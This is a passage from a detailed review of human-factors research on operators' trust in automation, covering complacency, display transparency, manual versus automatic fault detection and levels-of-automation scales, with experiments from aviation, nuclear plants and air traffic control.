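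Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that operators were more willing to switch from automatic to manual control than the reverse. When faults made automatic control impossible, they took over by hand. When disturbances made manual control difficult, very few turned to the automation, even though it was working, and some kept control by hand until the plant failed catastrophically. This underuse contrasts with the excessive trust that discussions of automation often concentrate on.

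### Complacency

Complacency means monitoring automation less than its failure rate warrants. Accident investigators had used the word for years before Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence of complacency's effect on performance, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They had 40 people use a desktop flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored four gauges for malfunctions.

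*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment of this design with 24 adults in more detail. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. The routine normally detected and corrected them, but when it missed one, the participant had to notice the gauge and press a key. For some participants, the routine caught the same number in every block, either 14 (87.5%) or nine (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between those two levels from one block to the next. The experimenters told all participants that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

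Participants whose automation varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose automation was constant continued to catch few. In a related 1993 study that Lee and See cite, all the participants worked with constant automation. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about their tendency to be complacent caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers, so the questionnaire evidently did not predict complacent behaviour. In the experiment with 40 people, the difference between constant and variable automation appeared after about 20 minutes. It disappeared when watching the gauges was the only task, because nearly everyone then did it well.

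Among participants with constant automation, reliability surprisingly made no significant difference. Those whose routine missed seven malfunctions in every block were about as bad at catching them as those whose routine missed two. If people simply matched their monitoring to the automation's record, the first group should have watched it much more closely. The groups were small, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected, but even automation that failed almost half the time apparently made people complacent. The researchers' explanation is that people form an opinion of a system early and keep it for as long as the system seems to behave consistently.

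The set-up suggests another reason. When neither the routine nor the participant caught a malfunction, the gauge corrected itself after ten seconds, and a green "OK" light stayed on throughout. A participant who was busy with the joystick would never learn what she had missed, so the routine would look more reliable to her than it was. The same can happen at work, where an operator who trusts the automation monitors it less, sees fewer of its failures, and so keeps trusting it.

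The participants may also have been busy rather than complacent, since the experimenters had told them to focus on the other two tasks once the gauges were automated. Moray later argued that watching automation takes attention from other work, so even the best strategy for someone with several tasks will miss some failures. Detection rates alone can't settle the question, because a person who overtrusts the automation and a person who sensibly attends to other tasks will miss the same malfunctions. To show complacency, a researcher has to establish how often the operator should have looked and then measure how often she did. Still, according to Lee and See, later experiments found the same pattern with experienced pilots and with infrequent failures.

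Briefly returning a task to operators can keep them alert, and is more practical than making a working system less consistent. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, the automation returned control of the gauges to participants for ten minutes, and afterwards they were substantially better at detecting its failures.

### Can operators trust a system they don't understand?

Muir and Moray's process-control operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed, which they could judge from how the plant ran. These results don't support the assumption designers sometimes make, that operators will trust a system once they understand it. Lee and See argue that trust matters most where the automation is too complex for anyone to understand completely, because trust lets people act anyway. The pilots whom Sarter and Woods tested used a flight management system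 every working day, although many of them could not predict some of its behaviour.

Better understanding can also reduce trust, and should if the system is poor. But in experiments by Victor Riley, people relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault in advance, presumably because they could tell when the fault mattered.

Understanding how a system works lets an operator tell which of its decisions are likely to be wrong. If she knows only that it is right 95% of the time, she can't tell which decisions fall in the other 5%. Knowing the rate may be enough if failures are random and frequent enough for her to estimate it, and if conditions stay the same. None of this holds for a highly reliable system that fails only in unusual situations.

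*Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) presents the Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model, which defines trust as a person's confidence that she can predict when the automation will go wrong. In this model, she forms an expectation, compares it with what happens, and becomes more or less confident in her next prediction. Reliability, appearance and all other factors affect trust only by changing how well she can predict errors. The theory implies that operators will easily lose trust in a very reliable system if its rare failures surprise them.

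To test part of this, the researchers asked 98 students to identify ships through a simulated submarine periscope, with advice from an automatic classifier called SAM, and analysed the results of 93. SAM was right about 48 of the 96 ships. It spoke in a monotone to a third of the students. For another third, its voice rose and fell at random, so it sometimes sounded as if it were asking a question. For the rest, its voice rose only on the part of the advice that was wrong, either the ship's type or its heading. SAM appeared as a humanoid robot to half of the students and as a camera lens to the other half.

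The measure of calibration was d′, calculated as

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the proportion of correct advice that a student accepted, F is the proportion of wrong advice that she accepted, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations. A student who accepts good and bad advice equally often scores zero. The average was 4.54 with the informative voice, 2.06 with the monotone and 2.16 with the random voice. If a student makes both kinds of mistake equally often, a score of 2.06 means accepting about 85% of the correct advice and 15% of the wrong advice, while 4.54 means about 99% and 1%. The robot's appearance made no difference. The random voice didn't help either, although students found it more human than the monotone.

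The informative voice marked every error, which no real system can do, so the experiment shows the most that such a signal could achieve. It shows little about how deeply students understood SAM, because a student could follow the voice without knowing why SAM failed in fog.

The other two groups reveal more about understanding. Carter and colleagues' figures suggest that these students had useful information for predicting errors, although the researchers write that they had none. SAM was always right in clear weather, always wrong in fog and right half the time in haze, and it was right about 67% of near ships and 33% of far ones. Since every combination of weather and range came up equally often, in haze SAM must have been right about every near ship and wrong about every far one. Anyone who worked out that rule could have predicted every error. The researchers had warned all the students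 that SAM had trouble in haze and fog, especially at long range, and the students learned after each ship whether their answer was correct.

Even after an accurate general warning and half an hour of feedback, the students don't seem to have learned the rule for when to reject SAM's advice. A student who accepted all advice in clear weather, rejected all of it in fog and tossed a coin in haze would score about 1.9, only slightly below the average of those two groups. With the random voice, students didn't improve between the first 16 ships and the last 16, and with the monotone the evidence of improvement was inconclusive. Students could also see the ships themselves, so their scores partly reflect how well they could recognise a ship without SAM.

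The students' ratings of their trust in SAM correlated with d′ at 0.36 overall. In the group with the random voice the correlation was zero, so students who reported more trust were no better at telling good advice from bad. To find out whether trust is calibrated, researchers therefore need to record which advice operators accept and whether it was right, as well as asking them how much they trust the system.

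## Does showing what the automation is doing help operators?

The informative voice in Carter and colleagues' periscope experiment told students only where the advice was wrong. Designers can also show operators what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next, which human factors researchers call transparency.

In other branches of engineering, "transparency" means nearly the opposite of showing what the automation is doing. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, distinguish "seeing into" automation from "seeing through" it. An operator sees through a remote-control link if it works so smoothly that she can forget it is there. Boeing took this approach with MCAS, a function of the 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated a risk of stalling. The company assumed that pilots would never have to intervene,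 so it left MCAS out of the flight crew manual and gave pilots no way to see when it was active. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor activated MCAS, and the crews struggled against it without being able to see or understand what it was doing.

Operators don't always need to see what automation is doing. Electronic stability control in cars, for example, silently corrects for lost grip, and Skraaning and colleagues see little reason to show drivers how it works. The case for transparency is strongest when operators may have to correct the automation or take over from it.

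### Three layers of information

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed the transparency scheme that researchers have used most. They wrote it for agents, meaning automation that pursues goals with some independence, such as an unmanned vehicle. The scheme applies Endsley's three levels of SA to the automation instead of the wider situation.

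The first layer covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. In one control system for unmanned vehicles, a dashed line on a map shows a possible route, and the line becomes solid once the operator confirms the route.

The second layer shows the agent's reasoning, including the limits it works within. Suppose the system recommends a vehicle to send to a target. The size of each vehicle's icon can show how soon it would arrive, and the icon's opacity can show how well its equipment suits the task. If the system doesn't recommend the nearest vehicle, the operator can see why at a glance.

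The third layer covers the agent's predictions and their uncertainty. Designers can colour the information behind a prediction green, yellow or red to show how reliable it is. Information is less reliable if, for instance, a report is old or bad weather has affected a sensor.

For the air traffic controller, the first layer might show which two aircraft are in conflict and what turn the software recommends. The second would show the route the software assumes for each aircraft, and the third would show how close they are likely to come, with a margin of error. If the software has an outdated flight plan, the second layer would show a route the pilot no longer intends to fly. But she would have to look at it, and when the software misses a conflict, no alert prompts her to do so.

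Chen and colleagues did not think every display needs all three layers. An operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Chen and colleagues also expected extra information to increase workload unless designers presented it well. They did not expect transparency to always increase trust, since it may reveal that a system is unreliable.

### What 17 studies found

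van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, looked for experiments in safety-critical fields that compared more and less transparent versions of the same automation. They screened 1,575 papers and kept 17. Nine were military, and the rest came from civil aviation, civil defence, driving, robotics and nuclear power. Participants in six studies had to judge the automation's proposals, such as which vehicle to send. In five they supervised the automation and stepped in when necessary, and in the other six they only watched it.

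The table lists a study as "better" if transparency improved the outcome on at least one measure or in at least one experiment.

| Outcome | Better | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA (nine studies) | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Workload | 4 | the other studies that reported it | 2 |
| Accuracy of decisions | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Response time | 4 | 1 | 1 |

van de Merwe and colleagues concluded that transparency shows promise for SA and performance, without adding to workload, when operators judge proposals or supervise automation. The results were clearest for judging proposals. In three of those studies, participants with more transparent displays accepted more of the good proposals and rejected more of the bad ones.

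Such a count gives a study with ten participants as much weight as one with 176. It also hides disagreements within studies. In an experiment on helicopters working with unmanned aircraft, transparency improved SA on SAGAT but not on SART. Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other people without experience of the job. Only four used experienced people, who in two of those studies were ordinary drivers.

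The evidence is weakest for participants who only watched the automation. They had little to do, so researchers rarely measured their performance. Their SA results were mixed. Operators in a similar position, such as an air traffic controller whose software is working well, are the most likely to fall out of the loop.

Researchers also disagree about the layered scheme itself, which eight of the 17 studies used. Chen, Barnes and colleagues wrote that, in their own experiments, performance consistently improved as agents became more transparent. Skraaning and colleagues judged it premature to call the scheme validated. They concluded from the published results that performance did not always rise from one layer to the next, and that effects on SA were weak or absent. Designers had also assigned the same kind of information to different layers, so two experiments on "level 2" transparency might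 have tested quite different displays.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

The review included only one nuclear study, *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), which reported three experiments with licensed operating crews in a simulator of a complete plant.

The first two experiments concerned automation of individual parts of the plant, including controllers, which hold values such as pressure steady, and interlocks, which block unsafe actions. These devices can act without the crew noticing. To make their activity visible, the researchers showed it next to the relevant component on the plant displays, added separate displays for following controllers and automatic programs in detail, and gave crews spoken and visual messages about what the automation was doing.

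With the transparent displays, crews responded faster to minor and major disturbances, detected more deviations in the process and achieved more of their goals, such as completing the steps of a start-up. They also rated their tasks as less complex. Their ratings of their own SA, made on SART, did not change in the first experiment. In the second they rose, but only when the spoken messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed. Because these are self-ratings, they are weaker evidence than the faster responses.

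In the third experiment, the automation carried out the plant's cold start-up procedure while the crew monitored it and intervened if it stopped. Without transparency, crews had to infer what the automation was doing from readings such as temperatures and pressures. With it, two extra displays showed the current part of the sequence, any alerts, and the automation's completed and upcoming actions.

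The extra displays did not improve the crews' situation awareness, reduce their workload or help them achieve their goals, and crews who had the displays detected fewer process deviations and verified less information about the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews couldn't follow the plant and the automation at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant.

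That explanation is plausible, but the crews in the first two experiments also had some separate displays and still benefited. In the third experiment, the automation also did much more of the work than in the first two, the crew had less to do by hand, and the researchers measured SA with a different test. The results therefore can't show whether the same information would have helped if it had appeared beside the pumps and valves. Skraaning and Jamieson concluded only that designers should be cautious about extending the principle from automation of components to automation that carries out whole procedures.

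### Why extra information can fail to help

Reading about the automation takes time that an operator could have spent on the process. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Army experiment in which 24 qualified aviators carried out four computer tasks at once. Automation could take over part of the work when a model estimated that they were overloaded. The display showed the automation's state and the reasons for its actions in some sessions but not in others. The transparent display increased workload, although the researchers had expected it to reduce it. With this display, the aviators also monitored the system less well and scored lower on comprehension and projection.

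Vogl and colleagues also varied who decided when the automation took over. Pilots had better situation awareness when they made that decision themselves, and the best when they also had a plain display. The researchers recommend showing pilots a plain display by default and letting them call up the explanation when they want it. This would reduce clutter, but pilots who don't suspect a problem would have no reason to call up the explanation.

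How easy information is to read matters more than how much of it there is. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), 142 students chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 120 missions. One group had no extra information, a second saw bar graphs of the system's final scores for each vehicle, and a third also saw how the system had calculated those scores. Correct decisions took an average of 14.2 seconds without the graphs, 19.9 seconds with the final scores alone, and 15.7 seconds with the calculations added. The third group also reported less workload than the second. The researchers credit the simple symbols they used, which let students check a calculation quickly.

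An explanation can also make an operator more confident in advice that is wrong. Gegoff and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which transparency made people more inclined to agree with the automation in general. In some of these, people became no better at rejecting bad advice, and in a few they became worse. In one study from the 2022 review, airline pilots had to check an automatic planner's suggestions for where to divert aircraft, and they checked less when the planner was more transparent. Checking less saves time if the plans are sound, but it is complacent if they are often wrong.

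### Better understanding or better information?

When a transparent display improves performance, the operator may have understood the automation better, or she may just have had better information about the process. The nuclear experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. A message explaining why a pump has failed gives the crew information about both the automation and the pump, and they could use it even if they had no interest in how the automation works.

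Gegoff and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effect of the extra information from that of the advice. Each student did half of the missions with a recommendation from the system and half without. To choose a vehicle, students had to weigh its travel time, fuel use and risk of detection, and adjust these for conditions such as traffic. The graphs made these adjustments for them, though sometimes wrongly. If the graphs helped mainly as information about the vehicles, they should have helped with or without a recommendation, but if they helped mainly by explaining the advice, they should have helped only when there was advice.

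Among students who received recommendations, those who also had the graphs chose the right vehicle 91% of the time, about half a standard deviation better than those without graphs. The recommendations themselves were right 82.5% of the time. Among students who received no recommendations, those with the graphs were right 86% of the time, which was not significantly better than those without graphs. These results suggest that the graphs helped students judge the recommendations.

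The support is weak, though, because the direct test of whether the graphs helped more with recommendations than without them found no significant difference. A gain can be significant in one condition and not in the other by chance, even if the true gains are equal. Students also noticed errors in the graphs slightly less often when they had a recommendation (93% against 94%), which suggests that they examined the information a little less closely.

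### Telling operators where a system is weak

Designers can also tell operators which cases the automation handles badly, without explaining how it works. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this with an AI model that predicted whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. They trained a second, simpler model on the first model's mistakes to sort people into groups by how accurate the first model was for them.

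The 272 participants each made 40 predictions. One group worked alone, and the other four saw the AI's predictions, which were right for 32 of the 40 people. The first of these four groups saw only the predictions. The second also learned beforehand that the AI was right 80% of the time, the third also saw the AI's confidence in each prediction, and the fourth also saw its accuracy for similar people.

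| Help given | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone, and the gain was less than two predictions in 40. Knowing the overall accuracy made little difference.

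The researchers chose the AI's eight errors so that four came with a low confidence or accuracy figure and four with a misleadingly high one. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, participants who saw either figure followed the AI less often when the figure was low and more often when it was high. They therefore made better use of the AI when its errors came with low figures, but worse use when its errors came with high ones. Behzad and colleagues suggest that showing accuracy for similar people calibrated trust slightly better than showing confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant.

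Participants in these groups did not report understanding the AI any better than those who saw only its predictions. Self-ratings are a poor test of understanding, but the result suggests that people can use a warning about a system's weaknesses without learning why they exist.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether confidence figures help. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing an AI's confidence improved users' reliance on it, while detailed explanations produced no immediate change. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, showing the reasoning behind advice made people faster and more accurate, but confidence figures had no net effect. When confidence was low, participants rejected more of the bad advice but also more of the good. A confidence figure can help only to the extent that it distinguishes right advice from wrong, and differences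 in how well the figures did this may explain much of the conflict.

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit from confidence estimates in a simulated task of avoiding collisions at sea. But when they told participants before the task which features of the situation the aid used, participants followed its advice more often and performed better. Instructions given in advance take no time or screen space during the work, but they can't alert an operator to a problem that arises later, such as an outdated flight plan.

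Without such help, users have to work out a system's weaknesses from the errors they see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people used a generative AI system to make diagrams, with errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its output. People used the system less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues leave it to later experiments to test whether people can also learn which tasks the system tends to fail.

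## What do studies of all-or-nothing automation leave unanswered?

Designers decide how much of a task to automate and what to show the operator about it. The early experiments on how much to automate compared a person doing the whole task with a machine doing it while the person watched. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which tested levels in between, calls this all-or-nothing comparison the traditional approach.

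In *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures*, Ephrath and Young (1981) asked whether a pilot should fly by hand or supervise an automatic controller. The answer depends partly on which role lets the pilot notice a fault sooner.

### Steering and watching

Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, asked five students from a basic flight course to keep a cursor on a target that moved around a small screen. In some trials the student steered the cursor with a control stick, and in others he watched a simulated autopilot steer it about as accurately as he could himself.

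Normally the stick's position mainly set the cursor's speed. In the failure, it suddenly began to set mainly the cursor's acceleration, which made the cursor harder to control. The student pressed a trigger when he noticed the change.

Students noticed the changes considerably faster when steering than when watching, but they missed more of them. With no other task to do, they caught an average of 48% within six seconds when steering and 69% when watching. They gave slightly more false alarms when watching, and Wickens and Kessel, who combined hits and false alarms into one score, judged detection only slightly less accurate when steering.

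Their recordings suggest a reason for this pattern. After a change, a student who was steering had to move the stick faster, and he could feel himself doing so. His detections built up most quickly in the first second or so. But his compensation also kept the cursor closer to the target, so if he missed the early cue, he saw less evidence on the screen that anything was wrong.

Ephrath and Young reported a larger speed advantage for a simpler tracking task. According to *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight* (van den Eijkel, 2023), people who were steering noticed a sudden change in about one second, while people who were watching took three to five times as long.

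Pilots in a landing simulator showed the opposite pattern. Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, had pilots fly the approach by hand, leave it to the autopilot, or control one axis (sideways or up and down) and leave the other to the autopilot. Each failure was a slow drift off course. A sideways failure, for example, took 100 seconds to put the aircraft about 1.25 degrees off. Pilots noticed a drift significantly faster on an axis that the autopilot was flying. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, adds that the 15 professional pilots missed failures only on axes they were flying by hand.

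### Why the results conflict

Landing an aircraft by hand is harder than following a target on a screen, so the pilots may have had too little attention left to look for faults. Wickens and Kessel tested this explanation by giving their students a second task, keeping an unstable mark centred with the other hand. Detection got worse by about the same amount whether students were steering or watching, and making the second task harder had little further effect. Ephrath and Curry also concluded that the pilot's role mattered more than the workload that came with it.

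The kind of failure probably matters more. The students had to steer differently after the cursor's behaviour changed, and they could feel the difference, whereas a slow drift off course does not require a pilot to move the controls in a new way. The pilots flying "manually" also still depended on automated guidance, because they were following a flight director, a mark on the display that shows what attitude the aircraft should have. When a failure occurred, the flight director was wrong too, so a pilot could follow it perfectly and still drift away from the runway.

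William Rouse suggested in 1981 that controlling a system helps people detect faults if the control task provides cues to the fault and leaves them enough attention to use those cues. His suggestion fits both sets of results, but he made it after seeing them.

Van den Eijkel compared the two roles again with 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator of a light twin-engine aircraft. When one engine slowly lost power, pilots took an average of 20.4 seconds to notice with the autopilot on and 20.8 seconds when flying by hand. Most pilots using the autopilot noticed the power loss from a falling engine gauge, while most flying by hand noticed it from the aircraft's movement or their own efforts to correct it. When ice built up, pilots took 77.7 seconds to notice with the autopilot on and 69.8 seconds by hand, a difference just short of statistical significance.

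### Several causes change at once

Suppose researchers compare air traffic controllers who work by hand with others who watch software detect and resolve every conflict. When the software fails, the second group takes 30 seconds longer to deal with the next conflict. At least four explanations are possible.

One is a lapse of vigilance while little is happening, which complacency may make worse. Gouraud and colleagues cite an analysis of NASA incident reports in which 77% of the cases of suspected over-reliance on automation involved a probable failure of vigilance. But such judgements rely on hindsight, as do those in accident reports where a loss of SA is given as the cause.

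The operator may also be watching attentively but processing the traffic passively, because she no longer has to decide anything. Gawron describes an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier in which thirty maritime students diagnosed faults with one of two systems that gave the same advice. One required them to enter readings from the affected equipment, while the other did the whole diagnosis. Students took more incorrect actions with the fully automatic system, which suggests that doing part of the work helped them.

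A third explanation is that automation has changed the feedback she receives. If the software sends instructions to the aircraft directly, she no longer hears the pilots read them back. In van den Eijkel's icing scenario, the autopilot held the nose down as ice built up, which hid the problem, but the control column moved forward at the same time. Of the 13 pilots who had their hands on the column, 11 noticed the problem before the nose pitched up out of control, compared with one of the seven who had their hands elsewhere. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so the more attentive ones may have been more likely to hold the column.

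Finally, the controller may lack practice at running the system by hand. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, found that people who had first controlled a system were better at detecting changes when they later monitored it. Practice at monitoring did not help people who later took control. If two people watch the same automation and only one has run the system by hand, that person may therefore be better at detecting a fault.

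Each explanation suggests a different remedy. Shorter shifts might help with vigilance but would not restore missing feedback, and a better display would not restore a lost skill. Comparing manual and automatic control cannot show which remedy the controllers need, because all four conditions change when the software takes over. Any one of them could account for the whole 30 seconds, or each could contribute some of it.

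A third group can help separate the effects of activity and feedback if it differs from each of the others in only one respect. Ephrath and Young had some people move a stick while watching a recording of somebody else's tracking, without knowing that the stick had no effect. These people, who were active but received false feedback, took only about 50% longer than those who were really steering, which suggests that being active explains much of the advantage of steering over watching. In a second experiment, the recording replaced the real signal two seconds before each change, and the people with false feedback were about as slow as those who only watched. This suggests that real feedback matters more, although the sudden switch may have disrupted the people who experienced it.

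### Mind wandering

An operator may also be thinking about something unrelated to the task, which psychologists call mind wandering. In studies reviewed by Gouraud and colleagues, people's minds wandered between 24% and 60% of the time. Mind wandering is more common in easy, long and monotonous tasks, so it is likely when operators supervise automation.

Casner and Schooler had pilots fly approaches in a simulator and asked them at set times what they were thinking about. The pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they were not interacting with the system. Automation had freed them to plan the rest of the flight, but they tended to think about unrelated matters instead.

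Mind wandering overlaps with failing vigilance, but the two may have different causes. Laboratory research on vigilance has found that monitoring is stressful and demanding, so an operator's performance could decline because the effort exhausts her. Gouraud and colleagues argue that exhaustion does not explain why minds wander more when automation leaves people with less to do. They describe a theory that could explain how mind wandering leads to a poor takeover. In this theory, an operator whose mind wanders takes in less of what is on the screen, so her understanding of the situation becomes less accurate. The screen then makes less sense to her and holds her attention less well, so her mind wanders further.

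The evidence that mind wandering causes out-of-the-loop problems is still indirect. Casner and Schooler found that automation can be accompanied by more mind wandering, but they did not show that mind wandering makes pilots slower to recover from a failure. Gouraud and colleagues also leave open how mind wandering relates to complacency. Operators who trust the automation too much may let their minds wander, or mind wandering may make them more willing to rely on the automation.

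### Three patterns that fit the same two scores

All-or-nothing studies also cannot show what happens between no automation and full automation. Suppose researchers build five versions of an air traffic control system, make the software fail, and record what percentage of conflicts controllers then resolve by hand in time. The invented scores below show three possible results.

| Version | Straight decline | Sudden drop | Best in the middle |
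|---|---|---|---|
| Controller does everything | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Software points out conflicts | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Software also recommends a solution | 60 | 40 | 95 |
| Software acts unless the controller objects | 50 | 40 | 75 |
| Software acts alone | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A study that tested only the least and most automated versions would find that performance after a failure was 80 and 40, respectively, in every case. The researchers would correctly report that full automation halved performance after a failure, but a designer could not tell from that finding which version to build.

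With a straight decline, every step towards full automation costs ten points after a failure. Suppose each step also raises performance by one point while the software works, and let p be the proportion of conflicts that occur when it has failed. A further step improves the overall result if

1 × (1 − p) > 10 × p,

which is true when p is less than 1/11. The same rule applies at every step, so the designer should automate everything if failures are rarer than that, and nothing if they are more common.

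If recovery drops suddenly as automation increases, software that points out conflicts improves normal running without harming recovery. Adding recommendations lowers recovery by 40 points, but letting the software act alone lowers it no further. The designer should therefore choose between pointing out conflicts and full automation.

If the best score is in the middle, recommendations improve both normal running and recovery. This could happen if they left the controller enough work to stay involved and enough time to follow the traffic. Full automation would then be a poor choice unless failures were extremely rare.

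Researchers can distinguish the three patterns in the table only by testing the versions in between, as Endsley and Kiris were among the first to do, in 1995. Testing the middle version would be enough, but if controllers scored 40 with it, researchers would not know which of the first two steps caused the drop. Studies also need enough participants. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and ten controllers use each version, each average has a standard error of about six points, so a study could easily miss a real ten-point difference between neighbouring versions.

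Even a clear pattern would not identify the cause, because software that recommends solutions changes the controller's activity, feedback and practice all at once, much like full automation but to a lesser extent.

### What the early experiments support

Despite these limits, the early experiments show that a person's role can change how quickly and reliably they detect the same fault, and that neither role is always better. When a system can only be fully on or fully off, an all-or-nothing comparison tests the operator's actual choice, provided that the task and failures resemble those at work.

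Wickens and Kessel's tracking experiments can't show whether operators lose skill after months without using it, because the students practiced for two days before the main trials and then alternated between steering and watching. Results from five student pilots also can't show how experienced operators would respond. The professional pilots in the landing simulator got different results, but their task and the failures they faced were also different, so experience may not be the reason.

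The students also knew that failures were coming. Each trial of two and a half minutes contained four or six of them, whereas an operator of reliable automation may go years without one. Van den Eijkel told his pilots that he was testing the realism of the simulator, and he mixed in flights without faults. Even so, a few recognized a fault when it came up again, and one said, "Here we go again with the engine". A researcher studying real surprise may get only one usable failure from each participant, so chance differences between people affect the results more.

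A sudden, total failure is also a limited test because it can make the need to take over obvious. But when the air traffic controller's software misses a single conflict, everything else appears normal. Researchers disagree about which of these events should count as an automation failure. Gawron describes a 1968 experiment in which pilots missed 39 of 216 failures when the autopilot stopped responding, but only 5 of 216 when it steered the aircraft slowly off course.

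Noticing a fault is also only the first step in a takeover. When Wickens and Kessel's students pressed the trigger, the computer restored the cursor's normal behaviour over four seconds. We can therefore learn little from their results about how well people return to manual control, because the students who had been watching never had to take the stick.

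## How can the amount of automation be graded?

To test the levels of automation between manual control and full automation, researchers need a way to rank them. Early advice on dividing work between people and machines did not provide one. In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people do better, such as exercising judgement, and what machines do better, such as responding quickly and applying great force smoothly. A designer can use such a list to decide whether a person or a machine should do a task, but not how they might do it together.

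### Ten levels of authority

The best-known scale comes from research on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators control these vehicles and their robot arms. In one system at their MIT laboratory, an operator could move the arm directly, or store the commands for taking a nut off a bolt and have the computer run them at the press of a button. She could also take back control partway through. Such a system is neither manual nor automatic. According to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he and Verplank proposed their levels of automation to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not.

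Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave a simplified version that researchers often use:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
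| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts on its own, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts on its own and informs the person only if she asks |
| 9 | Acts on its own and itself determines whether to inform her |
| 10 | Decides and acts without involving her at all |

The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters most when the operator is busy. Suppose conflict-detection software recommends that one aircraft turn while the air traffic controller is dealing with another. At level 5, the first aircraft stays on course until she approves the turn, whereas at level 6 it turns unless she objects in time.

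From level 7 upwards, the computer always chooses and acts, and the levels differ mainly in what the operator learns about its actions. A controller makes no more decisions at level 9 than at level 7, but she may know less about the traffic. The scale therefore combines the computer's authority to act with how much it reports. It also leaves out who gathers the information for the decision.

### Four roles

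Endsley and David Kaber developed another ten-level scale for air traffic control, piloting, advanced manufacturing and the remote control of machines. Operators in all these jobs pursue several goals at once, and many tasks compete for their attention and limited time. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, divide the work into four roles: monitoring (scanning displays to see what state the system is in), generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. The person, the computer or both can perform each role.

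| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
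| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

One aircraft can operate at several of these levels. Researchers who simulated the cockpit of the MD-11 airliner classified setting a speed, heading or altitude for the autopilot as batch processing, and programming a whole flight plan as decision support.

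Each of the four roles can be assigned in three ways, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations, and the scale includes ten of them. Six of the nine steps between levels only increase the computer's share of the work. The other three increase its share of one role and reduce its share of another. From level 3 to level 4, for example, the computer starts to help generate options, but the person takes back part of the implementing. From level 6 to level 7, the computer takes over generating options, but the person now selects alone.

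A difference in performance between levels 6 and 7 therefore can't show the effect of "more automation" in general. But because the scale specifies who performs each role, researchers can compare automating one part of a task with automating another. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes an experiment that made such a comparison.

Kaber and Endsley also wanted designers to choose a combination that would keep the operator involved both when the automation works and when it fails. They contrasted this with automating whatever the technology allows, a practice Bainbridge had criticised.

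### Four stages

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens took a different approach and graded each part of a task separately. They divided automation into four stages:

1. Information acquisition: gathering and filtering data, such as a patient's heart rate and temperature.
2. Information analysis: combining the data into an assessment or prediction, such as a diagnosis.
3. Decision selection: choosing what to do, such as which treatment to give.
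4. Action implementation: doing it, for instance with an automatic pump.

The stages correspond only roughly to the roles in Endsley and Kaber's earlier scale. The third stage includes both generating and selecting options, and the scale has no separate role for information analysis.

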